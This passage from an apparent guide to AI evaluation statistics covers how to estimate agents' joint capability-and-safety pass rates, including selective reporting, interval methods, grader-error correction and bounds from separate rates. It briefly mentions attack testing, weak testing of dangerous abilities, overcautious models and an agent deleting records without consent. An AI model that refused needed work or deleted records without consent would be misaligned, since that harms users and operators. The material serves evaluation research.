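A developer can also publish accurate results on some benchmarks and nothing on others. In *EvalCards* (a separate project from Evaluation Cards), Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) designed a one-page summary of a model's evaluations and filled it in from public reports. For Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, they found results on eleven capability benchmarks and no safety benchmarks, and they could not fill in the metric for six of the eleven. For OLMo-2 7B Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI, they listed nine capability benchmarks and one safety benchmark. They found no outside risk assessment for either model.

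The safety section for Qwen3-4B-Base is empty, so the joint pass rate could be anywhere between zero and the capability pass rate. This does not show that Alibaba hid a bad result. Qwen3-4B-Base is a raw model that other people adapt before use, and Alibaba may have had no safety test it considered suitable.

Ulurmak and Kurban also audited the public evidence on ten models, using model cards, safety reports and independent evaluations. They treat the audit as exploratory, so it cannot establish how common selective reporting is. They conclude that evaluators should report capability, behaviour under attack and openness about testing separately instead of combining them into one safety score. Separate scores make sense for a general profile of a model, since one combined score can hide a serious weakness, but they do not give the joint pass rate.

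### Favouring attacks that worked

A new attack that breaks a model's safeguards makes a better paper than one that fails, so researchers may write up only the successes. It is hard to measure how much this distorts the published results, because there is little record of the failed attempts.

A review from another field shows how heavily published results can favor one side. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, collected 82 papers that compared machine learning with standard methods for solving fluid-flow equations. Researchers claimed that machine learning did better in 76 papers, that it did worse in four, and that the results were similar or mixed in two. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 favorable comparisons used a weak version of the standard method. They reran ten of the studies with a stronger version,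 which did better than machine learning in seven.

Their percentages don't apply directly to attacks on AI models, but attack researchers face a similar temptation to publish successes and can also choose an easy target. They might report that an attack worked after testing an old model, switching off the filters that real users would face, or allowing hundreds of attempts. The extraction table records model version, safeguards and runs partly to catch this.

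### Opposite biases do not cancel

A developer usually benefits from a high joint pass rate and an attack researcher from a low one. In the earlier invented example, the developer's best result averages 85% although the true rate is 70%. If a group of researchers tries ten attacks on the same model, each in 20 runs, and publishes only the lowest pass rate, that rate will average 54% by chance even if none of the attacks has any effect.

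The midpoint of 85% and 54% is close to the true rate, but only because both sides ran ten tests of the same size. If the researchers had tried only three attacks, their lowest result would average 61% and the midpoint would be 73%. An analyst rarely knows how many tests either side ran, so averaging a flattering report with an alarming one does not give a neutral estimate.

The incentives reverse when the test is for a dangerous ability. A developer that wants to show its model cannot help build a weapon benefits from a low score, and may get one by not trying hard to bring the ability out. McCaslin and colleagues point out that readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a weak attempt to test it. The analyst should therefore note, for each row of the table, which result would have benefited the publisher.

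### A test that found no clear sign of strategic reporting

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for signs that developers inflate their models' scores. Most of the team works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They first put models and benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

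predicted score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

They then divided recent benchmarks into two groups, nine on which at least one of eight large developers had publicly reported a result and ten on which none had. If developers were training models for the benchmarks they report, or choosing to report benchmarks on which their models do well, the same models should look more capable on the first group than on the second.

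They did look slightly more capable, by 0.12 units, or about a fifth of the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on this scale. To see whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues repeatedly divided the benchmarks at random and measured the gap each time. They repeated this test with different benchmarks fixing the scale. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, meaning that on average about one random division in five produced a gap at least as large as the real one. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence of strategic reporting or of training for particular benchmarks.

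This is evidence against the idea that advertised capability scores are hugely inflated across the industry. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bias, because there were only 19 benchmarks and the gap was in the direction a bias would produce. An average over many models could also hide one company's bias.

The test was not designed to find individual results that a developer withheld. A benchmark belonged to the advertised group if any of the eight developers had ever reported a score on it, so a developer could publish one model's score and withhold the next model's without changing the grouping. Many of the scores came from Epoch's own tests or other outside sources, so the data include more than what developers chose to publish. When a model had several scores under different settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest, which makes it harder to notice when a developer reports only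 its highest score.

The benchmarks measure capabilities such as solving maths problems or writing code. None of them measures whether a model keeps to its limits while working, so the result does not rule out selective reporting of safety or joint pass rates. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, paid for the study and employs two of its authors. The code is public, so others can check the analysis.

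### The invented data set

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release model M, the customer-records agent from the definition at the end of the previous section. The company's release rule requires a joint pass rate of at least 80%. It searches for published results and finds three reports and two announcements of further tests. All these figures are invented and separate from the earlier invented example of 100 runs.

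| Invented data | Runs | Capability passes | Safety passes | Joint passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 20 | Not reported | Not reported | 18 |
| Report B | 30 | Not reported | Not reported | 27 |
| Report C | 50 | 47 | 47 | Not reported |
| Test D (announced) | 50 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Test E (announced) | 50 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

Reports A and B both show a joint pass rate of 90%, and Report C's two separate rates are both 94%. All the published rates are above the company's required 80%. But the two missing tests were planned to have 100 runs in total, as many as all three reports combined.

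Before doing any statistics, the analyst should write to the evaluators. Report C's evaluators judged capability and safety on the same 50 runs, so they can probably count the joint passes from their existing records. For Tests D and E, the analyst should ask whether anyone started the runs, how many they finished and why no results appeared. If the evaluators cancelled both tests before the first run, no results are missing. If they finished the tests and decided not to publish, the three published reports may be more favourable than the full record, and the estimate needs a correction. If nobody replies, Tests D and E stay in the table with their cells empty and the date of the unanswered request beside them.

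## Compute the rate and its uncertainty from one small result

Report A in the invented data set has 18 joint passes in 20 runs, or 90%. The methods below show how far the true rate could differ from that figure by chance. They do not correct for selective reporting.

### From a count to an interval

The calculation starts from the binomial model, which assumes that every run has the same chance θ of being a joint pass and that no run affects another. The probability of exactly x joint passes in n runs is then

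P(x) = (n choose x) θ^x (1 − θ)^(n − x).

If the true rate is 90%, a test of 20 runs produces exactly 18 joint passes 28.5% of the time. At 70%, this happens 2.8% of the time, and at 50%, about once in 5,500 tests. Report A's result therefore fits a rate of 90% well, fits 70% badly and nearly rules out 50%.

A 95% interval gives the range of rates that fit the data well enough. The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. Statisticians call the actual percentage the method's coverage.

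The textbook formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Writing p for the observed rate, the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For Report A, the formula gives a range of 76.9% to 103.1%, but a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. If all 20 runs had been joint passes, the formula would give exactly 100% with no uncertainty.

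The Wilson interval avoids both problems. The textbook formula calculates the typical error from the observed rate, whereas Wilson's method calculates it separately for each candidate rate and keeps every candidate within 1.96 typical errors of the observation. If the true rate were 69.9%, the typical error over 20 runs would be 10.3 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is just enough to reach 90%. Solving for both ends, with z = 1.96, gives

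[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The Clopper-Pearson interval, or exact interval, uses binomial probabilities instead of the bell-curve approximation. Its lower end is the rate at which 18 or more joint passes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 18 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible the analyst considered each rate before seeing the result. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, x joint passes in n runs give a beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + n − x. For Report A, this is Beta(19, 3), and the interval is its middle 95%.

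| Method | 95% interval for 18 of 20 | Coverage if the true rate is 90% and n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | 76.9% to 103.1% | 87.6% |
| Wilson | 69.9% to 97.2% | 95.7% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 68.3% to 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 69.6% to 97.0% | 95.7% |

The Wilson interval is a good default for a single pass rate. The exact interval suits a regulator who wants coverage guaranteed to be at least 95% and accepts a wider interval. The Bayesian method is useful when someone wants the probability of a particular claim. For instance, under the uniform prior, there is an 82% probability that the model in Report A meets the company's required rate of 80%.

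That probability depends on the prior, especially with so few runs. An analyst who expected a rate of around 70% and started from Beta(7, 3) would get 72% instead of 82%. Anyone reporting a Bayesian result should therefore state the prior.

### Simulations with small samples

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared these methods in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, using simulated evaluations whose true rates they knew. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000.

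Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every sample size, while the exact intervals were wider than necessary.

The bootstrap, a popular method, also did badly. It draws many new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and measures how much their average varies. If all 20 runs in a report are joint passes, every new sample will contain only joint passes, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%.

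The main simulation favours the Bayesian method because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as a prior. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the coverage of the Bayesian intervals was generally still at least as good as that of intervals based on the central limit theorem, and often better.

The textbook formula works well with enough data. For 1,800 joint passes in 2,000 runs, its interval differs from Wilson's by less than a tenth of a percentage point at either end. But Bowyer and colleagues argue that nobody can say in advance how much data is enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to use.

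In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also used simulations to choose methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 cases, and he too warns against the bootstrap. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases, a practical cutoff that he says is only loosely based on his simulations. Wilson's formula still works below 15 cases, but the interval may be too wide to be of much use. For example, five joint passes in five runs give an interval of 57% to 100%.

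### When no failures appear

If an evaluator looks for a serious violation, such as deleting a customer record without consent, and never sees it, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher.

Suppose the violation occurs in a share v of runs. The chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − v)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of v at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − v)^n = 0.05 and solving gives

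v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of Report A's 20 runs contained the violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 13.9%, the one-sided 95% upper limit. For n runs with no violations, 3/n approximates this limit because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this bound to the sizes of existing safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, its rate of harmful outputs could still be as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174. If it produces none on 2,100, the rate could still be as high as 0.14%.

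Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise AI systems, gives the number of clean runs needed for three common targets:

| To bound the failure rate below | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are one-sided bounds, which put the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side. A two-sided interval puts only 2.5% there, so its upper end is higher. For 60 clean runs, the one-sided bound is 4.9% and the two-sided one is 6.0%. An analyst comparing reports should check which one each evaluator used.

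The 0.57% is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the true rate may be far lower. A test with no failures also distinguishes poorly between low rates. A model that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 59% chance of completing 520 runs without a failure. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the same result is under two different rates. A 520-run test with no failures is only about 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, but about 14 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%. The same test can therefore provide strong evidence about fairly common failures but very little about rare ones.

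The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. If the agent deletes records without consent only when two customers share a name, and no test task includes such a pair, 2,995 clean runs do not limit how often it will do so in a company with many duplicate names.

### When runs are related

Evaluators often run a model several times on the same task or write many variations of one prompt. Results within such a group tend to be alike, because some tasks are easy for the model and others are hard. Treating the results as independent makes the interval too narrow.

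The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would carry as much information. For groups of m runs each, it is approximately

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If ρ is 0, the runs are effectively independent and lose nothing. If ρ is 1, every run in a group has the same result, so the whole group is worth one run. Even a weak correlation matters in large groups. Kaur gives the example of groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, where the divisor is 3.4 and 1,000 runs are worth only about 294.

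If Report A's 20 runs were four attempts at each of five requests, with a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same request, the divisor would be 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 and the effective sample size would be 20 / 2.5 = 8. Using n = 8 in the Wilson formula would widen the interval from 70–97% to about 56–98%.

Evaluators rarely publish the correlation, but it is sometimes possible to put limits on it. In AeroCopilotBench, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol had 159 joint passes in 219 runs, including all three runs on 39 of the 73 tasks. An analyst can estimate the correlation as

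ρ = (b − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

where b is the share of same-task pairs of runs in which both were joint passes. The 39 fully successful tasks supply 117 such pairs out of 219. The other 42 joint passes fall on 34 tasks, so between 8 and 21 of those tasks must have had exactly two. That puts b between 57% and 63%, and the correlation between about 0.22 and 0.52. The 219 runs are therefore worth somewhere between 108 and 152 independent ones.

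This correction applies when the analyst wants to generalise to new tasks. If the target population is exactly those 73 tasks, each extra attempt gives new information about one of them, so dividing by the correction factor would overstate the uncertainty.

The effective sample size is only an approximation. Kaur advises against putting it into the exact interval, which requires a whole number of independent runs, and recommends a beta-binomial model when groups matter. In this model each task has its own pass rate, and the task rates vary around the overall rate θ.

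Bowyer and colleagues fitted such a model by drawing many possible values of θ and of d, which sets how similar the tasks are, and weighting each pair by how well it explained the number of passes on every task. The correlation is 1/(d + 1), so a large d means similar tasks. The middle 95% of the weighted values of θ formed the interval. In their simulations with grouped questions, this was the only method with the right coverage at all sample sizes. A version of the central limit theorem formula designed for groups still failed on small samples. However, the beta-binomial model needs the number of passes on each task, which many reports leave out.

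Attempts by a human attacker can be even more closely related than repeated runs. If an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each one on the model's last answer, Kaur counts the session as a single trial. A second trial would have to start without any information from the first.

### An unclear unit in the Claude 2 model card

A small result can be hard to interpret when its unit is unclear, as in Anthropic's model card for the 2023 model Claude 2. According to Kaur, Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts and reported four cases where its response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

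Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive responses, so the share of harmful responses is closer to what a release decision needs, but Anthropic did not report how many responses were harmful. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would give a reassuring 0.24%, but it would divide a number of prompts by a number of responses. According to the card, the attack disrupted the model in about half of the sampled responses for one of the four prompts.

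The card does not report how many responses were harmful. If a prompt counted as a case whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four prompts contained between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of all responses. If Anthropic used another rule, such as averaging the five scores, some of the other 324 prompts could contain harmful responses too.

### Correct for the grader's mistakes

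The calculation so far assumes that every run marked as a joint pass really was one. But the grader may be wrong, particularly if it is an AI model judging whether another followed the rules.

Two rates describe a grader's accuracy. Its sensitivity, s₁, is the share of true passes that it passes, and its specificity, s₀, is the share of true failures that it fails. The runs it marks as passes are a mixture of true passes that it recognised and failures that it missed:

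marked pass rate = s₁θ + (1 − s₀)(1 − θ).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate to get the Rogan-Gladen formula, which comes from medical testing:

θ = (marked pass rate + s₀ − 1) / (s₀ + s₁ − 1).

Suppose an AI grader produced Report A's figure of 90%, and that it passes 98% of true passes but fails only 60% of true failures. The corrected rate is (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.50/0.58, or about 86%. In 100 runs with 86.2 true passes, the grader would pass 84.5 of those and 5.5 of the 13.8 failures, which adds up to the reported 90.

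The correction can raise or lower the rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the marked rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − s₀)/(2 − s₀ − s₁), and too low when it is above. For this grader the threshold is about 95%, so the grader overstates the rate for all but the very best models.

A grader's scores still need correcting even when it agrees closely with people. This grader would agree with a perfect human judge on 93% of runs, and its Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, would be 0.66, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". Yet it misses 40% of the failures. Arawjo shows that a real AI judge with substantial agreement could have led researchers to publish a false finding, and he warns against running statistical tests on uncorrected scores.

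To estimate a joint pass rate, evaluators should measure how accurately the grader judges whether a run passes both criteria. If one grader checks capability and another checks safety, their separate error rates are not enough to determine the accuracy of the joint verdict, because both may make mistakes on the same runs.

### Add the uncertainty in the grader's error rates

Correcting the rate also widens the interval, mainly because the formula divides by 0.58, which multiplies every difference by 1.7. Even if an analyst knew the grader's error rates exactly, applying the formula to both ends of Report A's Wilson interval would give about 52% to 99%.

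The error rates are themselves estimates from a calibration set, a group of runs that both people and the AI grader have judged. If this set contains m₁ true passes and m₀ true failures, the variance of the corrected rate, with p now standing for the marked pass rate, is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)².

The first term comes from the number of runs in the report, and the other two come from the calibration set. Lee and colleagues build their interval from this formula, adjusting the counts slightly so that it works better in small samples.

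Suppose people checked 100 calibration runs, and the grader passed 49 of the 50 true passes and failed 30 of the 50 true failures. For 18 marked passes in 20 runs, Lee and colleagues' method gives an interval of 49% to 100%. For 1,800 in 2,000 runs, it gives 80% to 98%. Without correction, the Wilson interval for 2,000 runs would be much narrower, at 89% to 91%. More runs cannot narrow the corrected interval much further, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 calibration runs.

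Good calibration data can be hard to collect for a model that seldom fails. At a true pass rate of 86%, people would have to check about 360 randomly chosen runs to find 50 failures. Too few labelled examples can produce impossible corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI recommendation systems, estimated specificity from only three labelled examples on a set of film recommendations, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

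*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also becomes unstable when s₀ + s₁ − 1 is close to zero. When it equals zero, the grader is as likely to pass a failed run as a successful one, so its marks contain no information about the true rate.

If runs are related, the interval has to account for that too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of 82 scientific papers, handles both problems by simulation. An AI classifier decided whether pairs of review comments were similar, with an estimated sensitivity of 61/70 and specificity of 91/94. The researchers resampled whole papers, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, applied the Rogan-Gladen formula, and repeated this 10,000 times. They used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Because this procedure includes a bootstrap, it would be risky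 with only five or ten groups.

Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that starts from the runs people checked. If people pass 84% of a random sample, and the grader passes 90% of that sample and 92% of all runs, the simplest version adds the two-point difference between the grader's rates to the human rate. The estimate is then 86%. A refined version, PPI++, adds only part of the difference when that reduces the variance.

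Lee and colleagues found that such methods can be biased when the calibration runs differ from the test runs, for instance because they contain more failures. The Rogan-Gladen formula still works when the share of failures differs, but only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A grader that detects deleted records but not missing consent will have lower specificity on a test with more consent rules. The safest calibration set is therefore a random sample of the report's own runs.

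Many reports omit the grader's accuracy, but an analyst can calculate the corrected rate for several plausible values of it. The results below assume that the grader marked 90% of runs as passes and has a sensitivity of 98%.

| Share of true failures the grader catches (invented data) | Corrected joint pass rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 92% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 60% | 86% |
| 40% | 79% |

At 40%, Report A's corrected rate falls just below the 80% the company requires, before allowing for chance. The analyst should therefore ask the evaluators for a sample of the run records and have people grade it, especially the runs marked as passes, because any missed failures would be among them.

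## Work out the joint rate when only separate rates are published

Report C in the invented data set lists 47 capability passes and 47 safety passes in the same 50 runs, but no count of joint passes. These counts are enough to work out the highest and lowest joint pass rates the model could have had in those runs.

### The highest and lowest possible rate

Write a for the capability pass rate, b for the safety pass rate and j for the unknown joint pass rate. Each of the four possible outcomes then has a share that depends on j:

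| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Joint pass | j |
| Unsafe success | a − j |
| Safe failure | b − j |
| Unsafe failure | 1 − a − b + j |

None of these shares can be negative. Because a − j and b − j must be at least zero, j cannot exceed either a or b. Because 1 − a − b + j must be at least zero, j cannot be less than a + b − 1. Putting these limits together gives

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(a, b).

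Statisticians call these the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. The joint rate could be anywhere between them, so narrowing the range requires more information than the separate rates.

In Report C, at least 47 + 47 − 50 = 44 and at most 47 of the 50 runs passed both criteria, or 88% to 94%. Multiplying the two separate rates gives 88.4%, or 44.2 runs.

The width of the range equals the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b. It is 6 percentage points for Report C because each criterion failed in only 6% of runs. If both separate rates were 50%, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

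### Add chance error

The range of 88% to 94% describes only the 50 runs in Report C. To cover the rate over endless runs, an analyst can calculate the exact interval for each possible count of joint passes:

| Joint passes in 50 runs (invented data) | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 44 | 75.7% to 95.5% |
| 45 | 78.2% to 96.7% |
| 46 | 80.8% to 97.8% |
| 47 | 83.5% to 98.7% |

The lowest and highest ends of the intervals give a range of 75.7% to 98.7%, which has at least 95% coverage whichever count is correct, provided the runs are independent. The missing count matters because the company requires a joint pass rate of 80%. The whole interval would be above 80% with 46 or 47 joint passes, but not with 44 or 45.

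Some evaluators test capability in one set of runs and safety in another. The bounds still apply to the true rates if both sets sample the same tasks under the same conditions, but each rate now has its own random error. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a paper on systems made of several AI agents, calculates an exact interval for each rate and divides the 5% chance of error among the intervals. With two rates, each gets a 97.5% interval. If each set has 47 passes in 50 runs, both intervals are 81.8% to 99.0%, so the joint rate is at least 81.8% + 81.8% − 100% = 63.6% and at most 99.0%. The lower bound is 12 points below the one for a single set of runs, so it is worth checking whether the evaluators judged both criteria on the same runs.

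### Rates from different tasks or settings

The bounds fail if the two rates were measured on different kinds of requests. Suppose a model completes 94% of ordinary requests but only 40% of requests that contain a planted attack, and its published safety score, also 94%, comes from the attack test. From the two published 94% rates, the formula gives a joint rate of 88% to 94%. But on requests with an attack, the joint rate cannot exceed 40%. Nobody has measured safety on ordinary requests, so the joint rate there could be from zero to 94%.

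The same problem arises if the harness, the model version or the safeguards differ between the two tests. An analyst should compare those fields in the extraction table before using the bounds. If any differ, each rate is still an upper limit on the joint rate in its own setting, but the lower limit is zero.

### Test the independence shortcut

Multiplying the separate rates is correct only if completing the task and staying safe are independent, meaning that the agent is equally likely to stay safe whether or not it completes the task. Otherwise, the product is wrong by an amount that depends on the correlation between the two results across runs. Statisticians write this correlation as φ:

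j = ab + φ √(a(1 − a) b(1 − b)).

When φ is positive, the agent tends to pass both criteria or fail both, so the joint rate is higher than the product of the separate rates. The joint rate is lower than that product when φ is negative.

Two of the benchmarks described earlier, BeSafe-Bench and AgentS4D, published enough detail to test the shortcut. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Agent and test | Completed | Safe | Possible joint rate | Product | Measured joint rate |
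|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, household planning | 65.8 | 30.4 | 0 to 30.4 | 20.0 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, household planning | 57.8 | 31.1 | 0 to 31.1 | 17.9 | 26.1 |
| RoboBrain 2.0, household planning | 55.3 | 36.0 | 0 to 36.0 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5, websites | 24.6 | 25.1 | 0 to 24.6 | 6.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5, phones | 24.0 | 68.0 | 0 to 24.0 | 16.3 | 17.3 |
| All agents in AgentS4D | 93.7 | 30.0 | 23.8 to 30.0 | 28.2 | 27.3 |

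The product was almost exactly right for RoboBrain, slightly too high for AgentS4D, and about a third too low for Qwen3-VL. An analyst who saw only the separate rates could not have known which to expect.

The measured joint rate can also equal the lower bound. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) checked whether numbers that AI financial analysts took from company filings matched the source, and whether they referred to the right company, period and unit. On questions about investment managers' shareholdings, Claude Opus 5.5 passed the first check on 414 of 423 claims and the second on 346. Between 337 and 346 claims could have passed both, and the actual number was 337. GPT-6 Astra was also at its lower bound, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one claim above it. These checks do not measure capability and safety, but they show that an analyst should not dismiss the lower bound as unrealistic.

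When both separate rates are high, multiplying them cannot overstate the joint rate by much. The product exceeds the formula's lower limit, a + b − 1, by (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 0.36 percentage points for Report C. The product could still understate Report C's joint rate by up to 5.6 points. For the invented model in the first section, with both rates at 80%, the product could be up to 4 points too high or 16 points too low.

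### Shared difficulty and overcaution

Suppose half of that invented model's requests are easy and half are hard. It completes 95% of the easy requests and stays safe in 95% of them, while both rates are 65% for the hard requests. Within each half, completing and staying safe are independent. Both overall rates are 80%, and the joint rate is the average of 0.95 × 0.95 and 0.65 × 0.65, or 66.25%. This is higher than the 64% found by multiplying the overall rates, because the hard requests lower both completion and safety.

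Now suppose the model is overcautious on half of its requests, completing only 65% of them but staying safe in 95%. On the other half it is not cautious enough, completing 95% and staying safe in 65%. The overall rates are again 80%, but the joint rate in each half, and therefore overall, is 0.95 × 0.65 = 61.75%.

Both effects can operate in the same model, and the overall rates do not reveal which is stronger. Separate rates for each type of task can help. If half of the 100 requests need a customer's consent, the evaluators might report these figures:

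| Invented data | Runs | Completed | Safe | Possible joint passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent needed | 50 | 48 | 30 | 28 to 30 |
| No consent needed | 50 | 32 | 50 | 32 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 | 60 to 62 |

The totals alone allow 60 to 80 joint passes, but the breakdown narrows the range to 60 to 62 because the separate rates differ sharply between the two types of request. If the model had completed 40 requests of each type and stayed safe in 40 of each type, the range would still be 60 to 80.

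Assuming independence within each group gives a single estimate instead of a range, but that estimate can be several points off. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tried this on a 2019 survey of American adults. Based on the separate shares of people with credit-card debt and with a car loan, the share with both could have been anywhere from zero to 40.6%. Assuming that the two debts were unrelated among people with investments, and also among people without them, gave an estimate of 21.2%. The actual share was 28.0%, which was within the bounds but nearly 7 points above the estimate.

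### Agents that fail together

Developers of multi-agent systems often multiply the agents' separate pass rates to estimate how often the whole system works. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this method on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy. In each task, one agent handed its work to another, and fixed code checked whether each agent had met its requirements. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance.

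In 6,000 of the missions, both agents were the same small Mistral model. At least one of them failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90.0%. The two agents passed 61% and 63% of their missions, so if their results were independent, both would have passed 38% of the time. Both actually passed 59.7% of the time, close to the upper bound of 60.6%.

Multiplying the separate rates makes the system look worse than it is if both agents have to succeed, and safer than it is if the second agent is a backup. If their failures were independent, both agents would fail on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%.

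Some of the overlap may have come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent gives the second a bad starting point. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also found strong overlap in arrangements where the agents never saw each other's work. Replacing the second agent with a different model reduced the 90.0% figure to 74% with a model from the same company and to 79% with one from another company.

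The experiment compared two agents, whereas a joint pass requires one agent to meet two criteria. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against assuming independence without checking, but it does not show whether capability and safety failures overlap in the same way. The BeSafe-Bench and AgentS4D figures are more direct evidence about that overlap, which was much weaker.

### Three or more criteria

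A safety criterion often combines several rules, and an evaluator may publish a pass rate for each. For m criteria with pass rates p₁ to pₘ, the bounds on the rate of passing all of them become

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ j ≤ the smallest pass rate.

The range of possible joint pass rates widens quickly as criteria are added. A joint pass for model M requires following ten safety rules and completing the task. If the model passed each of these eleven criteria in 94% of runs, its joint pass rate could be anywhere from 34% to 94%. With four criteria at 75% each, the lower bound is zero.

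Knowing how often criteria were met in pairs can narrow the range for the joint rate. Suppose an agent is judged on three criteria in 100 runs: completing the task, getting consent and keeping the customer's data private. It meets each criterion in 90 runs, so from these rates alone, it could have met all three in 70 to 90 runs. The evaluators also report that it met each pair of criteria in 85 runs. So of the 90 runs that completed the task, 5 lacked consent and 5 broke the privacy rule. At most 10 completed runs had either problem, which leaves at least 80 that met all three criteria. The total can't exceed 85, because only 85 runs met any given pair.

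With more criteria, a computer can do this calculation as a linear program, a method for finding the highest or lowest value of a quantity under a set of linear constraints. It has four steps:

1. List every possible combination of passes and failures. Three criteria have 8 combinations, and m criteria have 2ᵐ.
2. Give each combination an unknown share of the runs. No share can be negative, and all the shares must add up to 100%.
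3. Add a constraint for each published figure. If 85% of runs met both the first and second criteria, for example, the shares of all combinations that include those two passes must add up to 85%.
4. Find the lowest and highest share that the combination with no failures can have.

To allow for chance error, the program uses an interval for each published figure instead of a single value.

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied this method to 717 missions in which four copies of the same model worked on each task. From the four separate pass rates and the six pairwise overlaps, they calculated with 95% confidence that all four agents passed at least 24.55% of the time. Adding the four three-way overlaps raised this minimum to 41.16%.

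Much of the remaining gap came from allowing for chance error in all fourteen figures at once. Without that allowance, the figures put the rate of passing all four criteria between 52.7% and 53.4%. The observed rate was 53.3%, and an exact lower limit calculated from the count of runs that passed all four would be about 50%. The linear program is useful when nobody has published that count, but it is a poor substitute for it.

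Adding overlaps always narrows the range if the figures are exact. With estimated figures, however, each addition takes a share of the 5% chance of error, which widens the other intervals and can lower the guaranteed minimum. An analyst can avoid this by choosing the full list of figures and dividing the error among them before deciding which ones to use.

### Why more data can make a fitted model worse

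An analyst who wants a single estimate instead of a range can use a statistical model of how the criteria are related. A common choice is the Gaussian one-factor copula, which assumes that one hidden quantity, such as task difficulty, affects all the criteria.

Bhardwaj and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a simulation with three criteria, each with a 60% pass rate. Each pair passes together 46.5% of the time, and the fitted model estimates that all three pass together 39.2% of the time. But they also constructed a pattern with the same rates for single criteria and pairs in which all three pass together only 33.0% of the time. Data on single criteria and pairs cannot distinguish the two patterns, however many runs there are.

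They then generated data from the 33.0% pattern and used the fitted model to calculate a 95% lower limit. They repeated this 200 times at each sample size and recorded the coverage, which should have been about 95%:

| Simulated runs | Lower limit at or below the true rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 36% |
| 500 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 1% |

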